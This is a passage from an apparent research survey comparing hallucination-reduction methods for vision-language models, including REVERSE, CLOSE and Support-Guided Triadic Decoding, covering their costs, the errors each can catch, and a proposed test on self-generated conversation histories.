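The studies use slightly different image sets, so small differences between their results mean little. Verifier-Guided Decoding took 1.61 times as long as ordinary generation, and CLOSE took 1.07 to 1.50 times as long.

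### Errors that only one approach can catch

If a conversation already contains the statement that a dog is on the sofa, Support-Guided Triadic Decoding can discount it several turns later, whether the model or an experimenter wrote it, as long as the method can score the statement. REVERSE and its successors check only new text, so if they miss the error when the model first mentions the dog, they do not check it again in later turns.

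Within a single reply, however, the verification methods have the advantage, because Support-Guided Triadic Decoding scores only completed turns. If the second sentence of a caption invents a dog, the verification methods can remove it before the model adds a red collar in the third. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, makes a similar point about text models. Once a sentence names the wrong person, changing the weights of later words may only produce a fluent sentence about that person, while going back can change the name.

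Verification can miss a wrong answer that is just "yes". Neither REVERSE nor CLOSE improved accuracy on yes/no questions, and CLOSE never intervenes on them because the answer names no object. Yet LLaVA-1.5 was most vulnerable to planted text when the user asked whether an imagined object was in the image. The detector in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) could avoid this problem because it also checks the words of the question and changes the answer to "no" if any of them lacks support in the image.

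A false premise is difficult for Support-Guided Triadic Decoding because the user's questions remain in all three predictions. REVERSE raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions with a false premise from 17.1% to 31.8%. It often did so by returning an empty reply, after which Wu and colleagues prompted the model to explain what was wrong with the question. REVERSE also made the model more cautious, which lowered its accuracy on visually difficult questions from 39.5% to 31.5%.

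The two approaches could be combined, with one checking new phrases and the other rechecking old answers. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models tend to defend their first answer, so telling the model to double-check itself is a weaker option.

None of these image methods has been tested on a long conversation that the model wrote itself. Li and colleagues used supplied histories of at most five turns, including the final question. The studies of REVERSE, Verifier-Guided Decoding and CLOSE tested those methods on captions and single questions. Huang and colleagues fed a model's own replies back into its conversations, but their filter handles only text and does not check whether a reply is true.

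Such a test could give different results, because false answers would be rarer than in the benchmarks' false histories. Suppose that 10 of a model's 100 earlier answers are false, and that the scorer flags 80% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones. The method would then weaken eight false answers and nine true ones. The interviews in CEDI, where the model's own answers form the history, would be suitable for measuring whether weakening the false answers helps more than weakening the true ones hurts.
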